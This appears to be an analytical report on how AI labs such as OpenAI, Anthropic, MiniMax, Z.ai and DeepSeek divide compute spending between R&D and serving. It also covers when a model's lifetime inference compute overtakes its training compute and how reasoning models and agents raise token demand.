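OpenAI and Anthropic do little besides develop and sell models, so their compute bills are better evidence of how a language-model lab divides its chips than those of Google and Meta, which run their language models on the same chips as search, advertising and recommendation. At each lab with usable figures, R&D accounted for about half or more of compute spending in 2024 and 2025.

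Epoch AI collected most of these figures from press reports and from the documents that two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, published before listing their shares in January 2026.

| Lab | Period | R&D compute | Serving compute | Serving share | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | About $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% | Press reports; part of R&D assumed |
| OpenAI | 2025 | About $8 billion | About $8 billion | About 50% | Reported total; approximate split |
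| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% | Press report; serving derived from gross margin |
| MiniMax | January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% | Listing documents |
| Z.ai | January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% | Listing documents |

The shares are in dollars and cover serving only. Each lab's inference share is higher, because R&D includes inference done for research.

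The labs with the least revenue spend the smallest share of their compute budgets on serving models. Z.ai had revenue of $27 million in the half-year it reported and spent almost $7 on R&D compute for every dollar of revenue, while Anthropic spent about 90 cents. The two Chinese labs also publish most of their models for anyone to run, and when another company runs one, the cost appears in that company's accounts.

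### How Epoch AI derived the OpenAI and Anthropic figures

The 2024 figures for OpenAI come from documents that investors saw in September of that year and journalists later described. According to Epoch AI, the documents put training compute at $3 billion, inference at $1.8 billion and research compute at $1 billion, with the research figure "amortized" over multiple years. Because amortizing spreads a cost over several years' accounts, OpenAI would have spent more than $1 billion on research compute in 2024 itself. Epoch AI assumed a two-year schedule, which gives $2 billion, and added this to the $3 billion for training because it did not know how OpenAI distinguishes research from training.

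The serving share depends on that assumption. A three-year schedule would raise R&D to $6 billion and lower the share to 23%, while counting only the $1 billion would raise the share to 31%. The documents also relied on projections for the last quarter of 2024. Epoch AI checked the $1.8 billion against OpenAI's revenue of about $3.7 billion. The comparison implies that OpenAI kept about half its revenue after paying for inference, which is plausible but doesn't confirm the figure.

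For 2025, Epoch AI cites a reported total of $16.3 billion for OpenAI's spending on compute and describes the split between R&D and serving only as roughly even. On these numbers, OpenAI's spending on R&D compute grew by about 60% in a year, while its spending on serving compute grew about 4.5-fold and accounted for two-thirds of the total increase.

Anthropic's serving figure comes from its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the product. The Information, a technology news site, reported a 40% margin on 2025 revenue of $4.5 billion. The other 60%, or $2.7 billion, was direct cost, and Epoch AI treats all of it as inference compute. The $4.1 billion for R&D is Anthropic's spending on training its models, as reported by The Information.

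That direct cost may include more than serving compute. Anthropic shares revenue with the cloud companies that sell its models, and it reportedly paid them $360 million in 2025. If the $2.7 billion includes those payments, serving compute cost about $2.3 billion and the serving share was 36%. If the margin is off by ten percentage points, the share would change by about four points.

### Checking the totals against power capacity

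Epoch AI estimates how many chips the labs use, based on power capacity or cloud spending. These estimates provide a check on the labs' total bills.

The spending method is easiest to follow for Anthropic at the end of 2024:

- Anthropic reportedly spent $2.5 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. A growth curve through both totals puts spending at a rate of about $3.58 billion a year when 2024 ended.
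- Epoch AI assumes a price of $1.95 for one H100-equivalent for one hour, or about $17,100 for a year.
- Dividing the first figure by the second gives 209,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 145,000 to 298,000.

OpenAI's cloud bill rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025. For the end of 2025, the estimates based on spending and on power are within about 6% of each other. For the end of 2024, the spending estimate is about a third higher, but most of the power estimate's 90% range lies within the spending estimate's wider one. The spending estimates therefore imply 3.2-fold growth during 2025, and the power estimates 4.5-fold.

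This is fairly strong support for the 2025 total, because OpenAI's disclosure of its power capacity and the reports of its cloud bill are separate evidence. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts covers computing equipment alone. If it also includes cooling and other building systems, the power method would give a lower total. Neither method shows how compute divides between R&D and serving, so the estimate of that split rests on the reported finances alone.

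The evidence for Anthropic is less consistent. In a memo to investors, OpenAI estimated Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of its own. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute that year. Much of Anthropic's capacity may have arrived late in the year, and the company uses many Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium chips, which may be cheaper. The estimate could also be wrong, since it comes from a competitor.

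Epoch AI relied mainly on the memo and estimated a total of 1.19 million H100-equivalents, with a wide margin of error (842,000 to 1.72 million). Known sites make that total plausible. Epoch AI estimates that one Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, equivalent to 470,000 H100s, and Anthropic also rents Nvidia chips and TPUs elsewhere.

### Accounting choices that change the share

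OpenAI and Anthropic both let cloud companies sell access to their models but account for those sales differently. Anthropic books all the revenue, pays for the compute, and treats the cloud company's share as an expense. Before 2026, OpenAI booked only 20% of the revenue from Microsoft's sales of its models and did not pay for the compute. Anthropic's serving figure, unlike OpenAI's, therefore probably includes the compute used for cloud companies' sales.

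The table's serving share for Anthropic includes models sold through cloud partners, but OpenAI's excludes those run by Microsoft. Epoch AI's estimates allow a comparison on the same basis. Its high estimate is that the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models equal 25% of OpenAI's own fleet. Adding them would raise OpenAI's 2025 serving share from 50% to 60%. Models sold through cloud partners took roughly 10% of Anthropic's total compute, and removing that would lower its share from 40% to 33%. The gap between the labs is ten points in the table, but it would be 17 points if both shares excluded partners' sales and up to 20 points if both included them.

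OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated their agreement in April 2026, and OpenAI no longer receives any of the revenue from models that Microsoft hosts. If Microsoft's customers use those models more, the extra compute will count as serving, as this report defines it, but won't appear in OpenAI's accounts.

Running a chatbot for free users is still serving, but a company could book the cost as marketing and leave it out of its gross margin. Suppose a lab spends $5 billion on R&D compute, $3 billion on serving paying customers and $2 billion on serving free users. Its serving share is 50%. An analyst using a gross margin that excluded free users would count only $3 billion of serving compute and put the share at 38%. This accounting choice could matter a lot at OpenAI, which has a free version of ChatGPT and about a billion users. Epoch AI cautions that second-hand reports leave some doubt about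 the exact accounting, so the treatment of free users could explain part of the difference between the labs.

A lab's staff sometimes use its models for work that neither develops a model nor serves a customer. For example, Anthropic had about 950 Claude agents search biological datasets for 21 hours, using 210 million tokens, according to *Anthropic*, a company profile from the research firm Sacra. A company could count such inference as R&D or as serving. If staff use took 5% of Anthropic's 2025 compute, counting it as serving instead of R&D would raise the serving share from 40% to 45%.

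### What the R&D money buys

Only a small part of R&D compute goes to the runs that produce released models. Denain and Wu put final training runs at 9.6% of R&D compute spending for OpenAI, 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research, but the accounts don't show how it was divided among them.

OpenAI spent about $480 million of its $5 billion in 2024 R&D compute on final training runs for released models. Its total compute spending that year was roughly 7% final runs, 67% other R&D and 26% serving. A reader who took all R&D compute as the cost of training released models would overstate that cost about tenfold.

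To get these percentages, Denain and Wu compared a year of R&D spending with the estimated cost of training the models released over a year that began one quarter later, because a lab pays to develop a model before releasing it. They usually estimated that cost by converting each model's training FLOP to chip-hours at an assumed utilization, then multiplying by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour.

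For GPT-4.5, the largest model in OpenAI's total, Epoch AI instead estimated the cost from the training cluster, assuming 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at the same range of prices. The middle of those ranges gives a cost of about $390 million, most of the $480 million for all the final runs. With every input at its upper value, GPT-4.5's cost is $1.19 billion, or 24% of R&D compute spending. Final runs would still be a minority of that spending, but the 10% figure depends heavily on GPT-4.5's cost.

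MiniMax's percentage is uncertain for a similar reason. Denain and Wu estimate that its video model Hailuo 02 cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the final-run share falls to about 12%. That figure is a lower bound because they removed the cost of training those models but couldn't remove the cost of the research behind them.

The spending data are also inconsistent. Denain and Wu put MiniMax's R&D compute at $141 million for the twelve months to September 2025, while Epoch AI's other table lists $142 million for the last nine of those months. If the nine-month figure is right, the twelve-month total should probably be higher and the share for final runs lower. Z.ai's share may also be too high, because its R&D figure includes fees paid to outside compute suppliers but omits the company's own hardware.

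Final runs would probably make up a larger share of R&D measured in FLOP than in dollars, because they keep chips busier than experiments do. But the difference in utilization would have to be very large for final runs to account for half of OpenAI's R&D FLOP. They would need to perform more than nine times as many FLOP per dollar as the rest of R&D.

Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle whether labs behind the frontier spend less on exploration. Those labs might spend less because they can learn from what the leaders have already tried. MiniMax's share for final runs is higher than OpenAI's, which fits this idea, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's.

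### Anthropic's filing for 2026

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document US companies file before they sell shares to the public. It gives much better evidence of Anthropic's total compute bill than the earlier press reports. Anthropic reports one expense line for "compute and infrastructure", which rose from $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Sacra notes that the line includes spending beyond serving customers, so it can't be used to calculate a gross margin. The filing doesn't appear to divide the expense between serving and research, as neither account of it gives that breakdown.

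An amended version on November 2 added the third quarter, when Anthropic spent more on compute than in the previous six months. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts compute and infrastructure spending for the quarter at nearly $10 billion. Sacra gives $9.863 billion for the quarter and $18.808 billion for the first nine months, and the difference matches the $8.945 billion for the first half. Epoch AI's annualized figure of close to $40 billion is the third quarter multiplied by four, so it describes the current rate of spending, not a total for 2026.

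The filing also supports The Information's figure of $6.8 billion for Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense in 2025. The expense was $4.381 billion in the first nine months, which would leave about $2.4 billion for the fourth quarter. That is between the $2.0 billion of the third quarter and the $3.4 billion of the first quarter of 2026, as expected if the expense grew steadily.

The filing shows how Anthropic's total spending on compute and infrastructure has changed relative to revenue, but not how it divides between training and inference. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter article on the filing, calculated that Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. The figures for the other quarters in this table are calculated from totals given by Parekh, EconoTimes and Sacra.

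| Quarter | Expense, 2025 | Per dollar of revenue, 2025 | Expense, 2026 | Per dollar of revenue, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $0.9 billion | $2.51 | $3.4 billion | $0.72 |
| Second | $1.4 billion | $1.77 | $5.6 billion | $0.48 |
| Third | $2.0 billion | $1.48 | $9.9 billion | $0.58 |

Anthropic's revenue has grown much faster than its compute, but this doesn't show that serving now uses more compute than R&D. The ratio of compute to revenue would also fall if Anthropic served each customer with less compute, and in that case the serving share might not have changed.

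In the first quarter of 2025, serving customers could have taken at most 40% of Anthropic's compute expense, unless Anthropic served them at a loss. The 40% gross margin that Epoch AI used for 2025 does not fit the figures for the third quarter of 2026. On revenue of $17 billion, it would imply direct costs of $10.2 billion, more than Anthropic's entire compute expense. The margin must therefore have risen, unless a good part of those costs was something other than compute.

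If all direct costs were compute, a 60% margin in that quarter would mean that serving took $6.8 billion, or 69% of Anthropic's compute spending. Serving's share would be 52% at a 70% margin and 34% at an 80% margin. Without knowing the margin, we can tell from the filing only that the share could be anywhere from a third to more than two-thirds.

Anthropic's compute bill grew more in the third quarter than the amount of computing it bought, because some of that compute came at higher short-term prices. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company attributed its operating loss mainly to two items, one of which was $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments. This compute was equal to about half of the quarter's compute and infrastructure expense, and it "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity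 under multi-year contracts.

The higher price of short-term compute could also distort the split. If Anthropic used all its short-term compute for customers and everything else for R&D, and short-term chips cost 50% more, serving would be 51% of the dollars but only 41% of the chip-hours. Price cuts also affect the ratio in the table, because they raise compute per dollar of revenue even if the chips do the same work. They reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

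### OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times what it spent in 2025, according to Epoch AI. This figure is a planned total that isn't split between R&D and serving.

Revenue gives a rough idea of what the division could be. By August 2026, OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). If annual revenue is $40 billion and OpenAI keeps half of it after paying for inference, as the 2024 figures implied, inference will cost $20 billion, or 40% of the planned compute budget. If it keeps only 30%, inference will cost $28 billion, or 56%. Both estimates would be higher if OpenAI leaves any free use out of its margin.

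## One model's lifetime inference compared with its training

A company's accounts combine the compute for many models, but the comparison is simpler for a single model. The developer does the final training run once, while the compute for serving grows with every request. A model that stays in use long enough will therefore take more compute to serve than to train.

### When serving catches up

Training takes about 6ND FLOP and serving takes about 2N FLOP per token. If S is the number of tokens the model has served, the two totals are equal when:

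2N × S = 6N × D, or S = 3D

N cancels out, so the break-even point depends on the amount of training text and not on the model's size.

Take a model with 100 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens:

- Training takes 6 × 100 billion × 20 trillion, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
- Serving takes 2 × 100 billion, or 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token.
- Serving matches training after 60 trillion tokens, or 60 days at a trillion tokens a day.

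After a year at that rate, serving would account for 86% of the combined total.

Cached tokens barely count toward the 60 trillion, and some users send mostly cached tokens. In *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026), AI agents working on a biology project used 75.1 billion tokens from the Chinese lab DeepSeek's service, of which only 1.41 billion (1.9%) were uncached. If all the example model's traffic had the same uncached share, reaching 60 trillion uncached tokens would take almost nine years instead of 60 days. Inference compute would match training compute sooner than that, perhaps much sooner, because attention to the long cached text also takes compute.

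Measured in chip-hours, the break-even point comes sooner if utilization is lower in serving than in training. On identical chips, it is 3D tokens times the ratio of serving utilization to training utilization. If utilization is 10% in serving and 30% in training, the example model breaks even after 20 trillion tokens, or 20 days.

Utilization depends heavily on how many people use a system at once. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) estimates the cost of running R1, DeepSeek's first major reasoning model. On a small system serving about 16 users, each at 17 tokens per second, a million output tokens cost about $21, compared with $0.26 on a 96-GPU cluster. A provider with few users could therefore spend as much on serving as on training after generating a small fraction of the tokens a large provider would need.

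### Testing the rule on DeepSeek

DeepSeek has published enough figures to calculate when the compute used to run V3, the model on which it built R1, would equal the compute used to train it. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s and used 14.8 trillion tokens, according to *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025). DeepSeek served V3 and R1 on an average of 226.75 servers, each with eight H800s, over 24 hours on February 27 and 28, 2025, according to Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%*.

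- Serving took 226.75 × 8 × 24, or 43,536 chip-hours a day.
- At that rate, it would match V3's training after 2,788,000 ÷ 43,536, or about 64 days.

The break-even date is later when measured in FLOP. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) reports 608 billion input tokens for the same day, of which 342 billion came from the cache, and 168 billion output tokens. Excluding the cached tokens, 434 billion needed a forward pass. V3's break-even point is three times its 14.8 trillion training tokens, or 44.4 trillion tokens, which would take 102 days at that rate. Counting the cached tokens as well would give 57 days.

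DeepSeek's processing speeds explain the difference between 64 and 102 days. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) lists the serving speeds, and dividing V3's training tokens by its chip-hours gives the training speed.

| Type of token | Tokens per second per H800 | FLOP, relative to a training token | Chip time, relative to a training token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,475 | 1 | 1 |
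| Uncached input | 4,026 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Output | 1,850 | 0.33 | 0.80 |

Reading a fresh input token took about a third as much chip time as training on a token, close to what the FLOP rule predicts. Writing an output token took more than twice the predicted time. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) finds that, in a similar DeepSeek model, decode (writing output) performs about 11 operations per byte read from memory with 64 requests in a batch, while prefill (reading input) performs roughly 1,000.

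Overall, DeepSeek's serving performed about 63% as many FLOP per chip-hour as its training, a much smaller gap than the threefold one in the example. The real gap was probably even smaller, because these FLOP counts leave out attention, and each output token attended to an average of 4,989 cached tokens, according to Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, which reprints DeepSeek's own account. Including attention would probably reduce the 102 days somewhat.

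### What the 64 days leave out

R1's own training makes little difference. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek used 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, a preliminary version, and about 80 hours to train R1. Creating training examples took another 5,000 GPU-hours. The total is about 147,000 GPU-hours, which adds 3.4 days.

Earlier experiments could add far more compute. At the three companies Denain and Wu studied, final training runs accounted for between 10% and 23% of R&D compute spending. If V3's run was a similar share of DeepSeek's R&D compute, serving the model would take between nine months and almost two years to match the R&D total.

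Counting other companies' use of the models would bring the date forward. DeepSeek's figures cover only requests through its own website, app and API, but anyone can download the models and run them elsewhere. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports 10.9 million downloads of R1 from Hugging Face. Downloads don't show how many tokens those copies processed, but other hosts had a financial reason to offer the model. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports that a group that develops serving software ran it on 96 H100s for $0.20 per million output tokens, about a fifth of DeepSeek's API price.

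A single day is also a weak basis for a lifetime average, and this one fell in an unusually busy period. Four weeks earlier, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) wrote in *DeepSeek Debates* that DeepSeek's daily traffic was much higher than Claude's or Gemini's. V3 probably had fewer users when it first came out, in which case serving took more than 64 days from release to match training. The average server count also understates the capacity DeepSeek needed for busy hours. If DeepSeek had kept its peak of 278 servers reserved all day, serving would have matched training in 52 days.

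### Training smaller models for longer

A developer that expects heavy use can reduce the combined compute for training and inference by training a smaller model on more data. A smaller model takes less compute per token served, and the extra training data can make up for its size.

Developers long took their model sizes from the "Chinchilla" scaling law, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022. It predicts a model's loss, a measure of its errors in predicting the next token:

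L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

No model can reach a loss below E. The other two terms shrink as parameters and training tokens increase, and researchers estimate A, B, α and β from many training runs. For a fixed amount of training compute, loss is lowest at about 20 training tokens per parameter. That calculation doesn't include the compute used to run the model after training.

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, fixed the loss instead of the budget and looked for the model that reaches it with the least total compute, 6ND + 2NS. In one of their examples, a developer plans a 13-billion-parameter model and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens over its lifetime. A 7-billion-parameter model could match its quality with more training:

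- Inference compute falls from 5.2 × 10²² to 2.8 × 10²² FLOP, a saving of 2.4 × 10²².
- Training compute rises by about 0.7 × 10²².
- The developer saves 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, or 17% of the original total.

This choice also changes how total compute divides between training and inference. In another example, the developer expects 10 trillion tokens of inference and replaces a 30-billion-parameter model with a 13.6-billion-parameter one trained on 2.84 times as much data. Training compute rises by 29%, inference compute falls by 55%, and the total falls by 28%. These figures imply that inference's share drops from about 68% to 43%. When a developer plans for heavy use, inference's share can therefore be lower than one would expect from the number of users.

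Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models, with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, to check whether small models keep improving with so much data. The models did keep improving, even at 10,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest. But scaling laws fitted to runs with ordinary amounts of data overestimated the benefit of the extra tokens, so the savings estimated above are probably too high.

Lower utilization in serving strengthens the case for small models. When Sardana and colleagues assumed 50% utilization for training and 1% for generating output, a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model serving 2 trillion tokens cost 36% more than the cheapest model of equal quality. It used only 1.3% more FLOP than the equally good model that used the fewest. A large provider today would probably gain less from choosing a smaller model. DeepSeek's chips performed about 42% as many FLOP per second when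 generating output as in training, compared with 2% under the assumed utilization rates.

Developers train small models far past the Chinchilla ratio. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, almost 1,900 per parameter. The ratio is harder to interpret for models that use only some of their parameters at a time. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which is 400 per active parameter but only 22 per parameter when all parameters are counted.

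### Counting repeated attempts

The calculation by Sardana and colleagues assumes that the model answers each request once. Some systems instead run a model many times on one problem and keep a successful attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a 65% chance of solving it within ten attempts.

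Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, added the number of attempts, k, to the scaling law. With an inference budget of C FLOP per token, a model with N parameters can make C/(2N) attempts, so halving its size doubles the number of attempts. They fitted their laws to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters and tested them on eight tasks, including LAMBADA, in which a model must supply the last word of a passage. On LAMBADA, a model with 37 million parameters, trained on roughly 3,100 tokens per parameter, succeeded on 49.9% of the passages with 27 attempts. The best Chinchilla-style model had 455 million parameters, so the same budget allowed only about two attempts, and it succeeded on 27.3%.

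The small models did better on all eight tasks, though on one task both models almost always failed, scoring 0.14% and 0.07%. They also did better on the three tasks that the team repeated after further training, but the best ratio of tokens to parameters fell somewhat. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, so the result may not hold for frontier models. A high success rate over many attempts is useful only if something, such as a program that tests code, can identify a correct attempt.

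These comparisons can obscure how much compute very long training wastes. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) also models success over repeated attempts, and one of its scaling laws predicts that success from the numbers of parameters and training tokens. Under that law, going slightly past the best ratio of tokens to parameters wastes almost no compute, but going far past it can produce a model no better than one trained at the best ratio with a small fraction of the compute. The waste is justified only if the developer expects the model to be used enough for the savings in inference compute to outweigh it.

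Roberts and colleagues set separate budgets for training and inference, so their laws can't be used to work out how large each budget should be. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) puts parameters, training data and inference tokens under one fixed budget, which is closer to the choice a developer faces.

### The argument for spending equal amounts

Ege Erdil argued in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* (2024) that developers should use similar amounts of compute for training and inference. Erdil started from the coincidence that OpenAI's annual inference seemed to take about as much compute as training a model on 10 trillion tokens. The company was generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year, and training a model on 10 trillion tokens takes as much compute as generating 30 trillion.

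Suppose a model's performance depends on T^a × I^b, where T is training compute, I is lifetime inference compute, and a and b measure how much each one helps. The cheapest mix follows in three steps:

- Increasing T by 1% improves performance by about a%.
- The developer can then reduce I by a/b % and return to the original performance.
- This saves money as long as a/b % of I is more than 1% of T. The cheapest mix is where the two are equal, which gives I/T = b/a.

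If a tenfold increase in training compute improves a model as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute, the developer should divide compute equally between the two. Erdil gives the example of a lab that uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. If ten times the training lets the lab get the same performance with a tenth of the inference, it can switch to 10 units of each and cut its total from 101 to 20. If ten times the training allowed a hundredth of the inference, training should get two-thirds of the compute.

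The ratio does not depend on the number of users. More users justify using more compute for training, because every request benefits. If a equals b, a developer that expects four times as many requests should double its training compute and halve the inference compute per request. Total inference compute then doubles too, so the split stays even.

Erdil's evidence that a and b are similar comes from an earlier Epoch AI survey, *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*. For each technique, the survey estimated how far a developer could reduce one kind of compute by increasing the other. The last column shows the results of applying Erdil's formula to those ranges.

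| Technique | Range in training compute | Range in inference compute | Implied inference share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing model size and training data | 16-fold | 5-fold | 63% |
| Searching ahead in games | 40-fold | 40-fold | 50% |
| Removing parameters after training | About 10-fold | About 10-fold | 50% |
| Repeated attempts, expensive to check | 10-fold | 28-fold | 41% |
| Repeated attempts, cheap to check | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold | 33% |

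The shares are rough because the formula requires the rate of exchange at the developer's current position, and the table gives only averages over the widest possible range. The survey also dates from 2023, before reasoning models. According to the survey, lifetime inference often greatly exceeded training, so developers then were either not following this rule or unable to follow it.

Moderate departures from the best split waste little compute. If a equals b, a developer that uses twice as much compute for inference as for training uses only 6% more in total than necessary. At ten times as much, the excess is 74%. The argument is therefore a reason to doubt that either use will permanently take 90% of the total, but we can't use it to determine whether inference should take 40% or 60%.

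### Short lifetimes, distillation and changing prices

The argument assumes that developers know in advance how much people will use a model, since they can't change the training run afterward. Suppose a developer plans for the example model to serve 60 trillion tokens over its lifetime, so that inference uses as much compute as training. If a competitor's release cuts that to 6 trillion, inference will be only 9% of the total. If the model instead serves 600 trillion, inference will be 91%.

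A developer that expects a model to have a short lifetime can keep training and inference compute in balance by training the model with less compute. A training run can also stay useful for longer than release dates suggest. DeepSeek released an updated V3 in March 2025, three months after the original. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* lists the same training tokens and chip-hours for the update, which suggests that DeepSeek reused the original pretraining. V4 arrived in April 2026, when LMSYS (2026) added support for it. If DeepSeek had served V3 and models built on it at the February 2025 rate for the 16 months between the original V3 and V4, serving would have taken more than seven times as many chip-hours as V3's training.

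It is also unclear what should count as training. In 2024, OpenAI spent nearly four times as much on serving models as on final training runs, but only about a third as much as on all R&D compute. Experiments improve models too, so there is a good case for counting them as training, but many also benefit later models.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, makes this problem worse. Epoch AI's *Train Once, Deploy Many* lists it among the techniques that increase training compute to reduce inference compute. Suppose the developer of the 100-billion-parameter example uses that model to train a 10-billion-parameter model, also on 20 trillion tokens, and serves only the small one. The small model's inference compute equals its own training compute after 60 trillion tokens, as before. It equals the training compute of both models after 660 trillion,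 not counting the compute the large model used to write its outputs.

Developers can't always trade training for inference freely. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI chose a smaller final run for GPT-5 mainly because new reinforcement learning methods gave better returns. Applying them to a larger model would have taken too long while competitors were gaining. Lower inference costs may also have contributed, but Epoch AI considers it unclear how much they mattered.

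Falling prices change the optimal split of FLOP but not of spending. If T and I have different prices, the same derivation shows that the ratio of spending should be b/a. If a and b are equal and inference compute costs half as much per FLOP as training compute because the developer buys it later, the developer should still divide its money evenly, but inference will take two-thirds of the FLOP. Low utilization has the opposite effect because it makes each inference FLOP more expensive.

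Serving costs are hard to plan for because they can change a lot within weeks of a release. SemiAnalysis found that DeepSeek V4 ran more than 100 times faster on AMD chips by its 26th day than at launch. Most of that speedup probably came from AMD fixing software that had barely worked at first, so we can't infer much from it about chips that ran the model well from the beginning. The price of a lab's best model doesn't always fall. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million uncached input tokens for R1 in early 2025, while *Can AI Scientists Coordinate at Runtime?* (2026) gives a peak-hour price of $1.32 for V4 Pro in September 2026.

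## How reasoning models and agents raise demand

The compute a provider needs to serve a model is the product of four factors:

serving compute = users × tasks per user × tokens per task × compute per token

If a provider's number of users doubles, each user submits 50% more tasks, and each task takes four times as many tokens, the provider has to process 12 times as many tokens. If it also halves the compute per token, its total compute rises sixfold.

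### How fast each factor is growing

The evidence on users is limited. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily AI use has more than doubled. Someone who switches from weekly to near-daily use adds tasks without adding a user, so the figure combines the first two factors.

Use per person can grow much faster in small groups. Emberson reports in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month. That pace can't last, since it would mean 4,096-fold growth in a year. Much of this work is probably R&D rather than serving customers.

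Better figures exist for tokens per task. The average input to a single request grew from about 1,500 tokens to more than 6,000 in less than two years, according to *推理时代，中国算力的机会在哪里* (Liu, Yang and Li, 2026), an article on China's opportunities in the inference market. Epoch AI cites similar data from OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models. The average request there has about 6,000 input tokens and 800 output tokens.

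Compute per token is rising in some uses and falling in others. The largest models are still growing. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, compared with 1 trillion for Kimi K2.6, and *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) puts K3 in the same range as Anthropic's largest recent models. Those are total parameters, so the FLOP per token may have risen by less. Meanwhile, small models are now good enough for many of the tasks that used to need a large one.

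### Longer answers

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. It can try an approach, check the result and start again. Each step becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next token. Generating these extra tokens takes many more forward passes, so the model does more computation on each problem.

DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero, the preliminary version of R1, gave longer and more accurate answers as training progressed. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Late in training, DeepSeek raised the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both the score and the answer length jumped.

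Reasoning models write about eight times as much output as ordinary models on average, according to an Epoch AI finding that Liu and colleagues cite. Total compute rises by less because the input doesn't change. For a request with 6,000 input tokens, lengthening the output from 500 tokens to 4,000 raises FLOP by about 54%. At the speeds DeepSeek reported for serving V3 and R1, writing a token took more than twice as long as reading one, so chip time for the same request roughly doubles.

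The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2025 that much of the improvement from reinforcement learning came from these longer answers. An improvement that depends on longer answers requires extra compute for every request, whereas one that makes a model better at the same answer length requires extra compute only during training. In the previous section's example, a model's serving compute matched its training compute after 60 trillion tokens. If its answers become eight times as long, it reaches that total after an eighth as many answers, ignoring input tokens.

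However, newer models can need fewer tokens to do equally well. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a blog post about Epoch AI's data, compares two OpenAI models on a set of university-level mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini solved about 27% of them at its high reasoning setting and wrote 43 million tokens. In December, GPT-5.2 got the same score at its low setting with 5 million. But OpenAI doesn't publish the models' sizes, and if GPT-5.2 uses more compute per token, compute fell by less than the number of tokens did.

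Another reply is that better training can help more than a longer answer. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* reports that upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling the older model's token budget did. This is weaker evidence against Ord, because doubling is small compared with the eightfold difference between reasoning models and ordinary ones.

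Epoch AI's index of model capabilities gives Ord some support. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. Labs have probably put less work into models without reasoning, though, so the gap may exaggerate what the longer answers contribute. Ord seems right that reasoning moved part of the cost of better performance from training to serving. Later training has since cut much of that serving cost for any fixed level of performance.

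### Why agents read so much

Anthropic reports that agents usually use about four times as many tokens as chats, and that systems of several agents use about 15 times as many as chats. In its research product, a lead agent plans the work and starts other agents that search in parallel. This system did 90.2% better than a single agent on Anthropic's internal tests. For example, it found the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500 by dividing up the list, while a single agent searched one company after another and failed.

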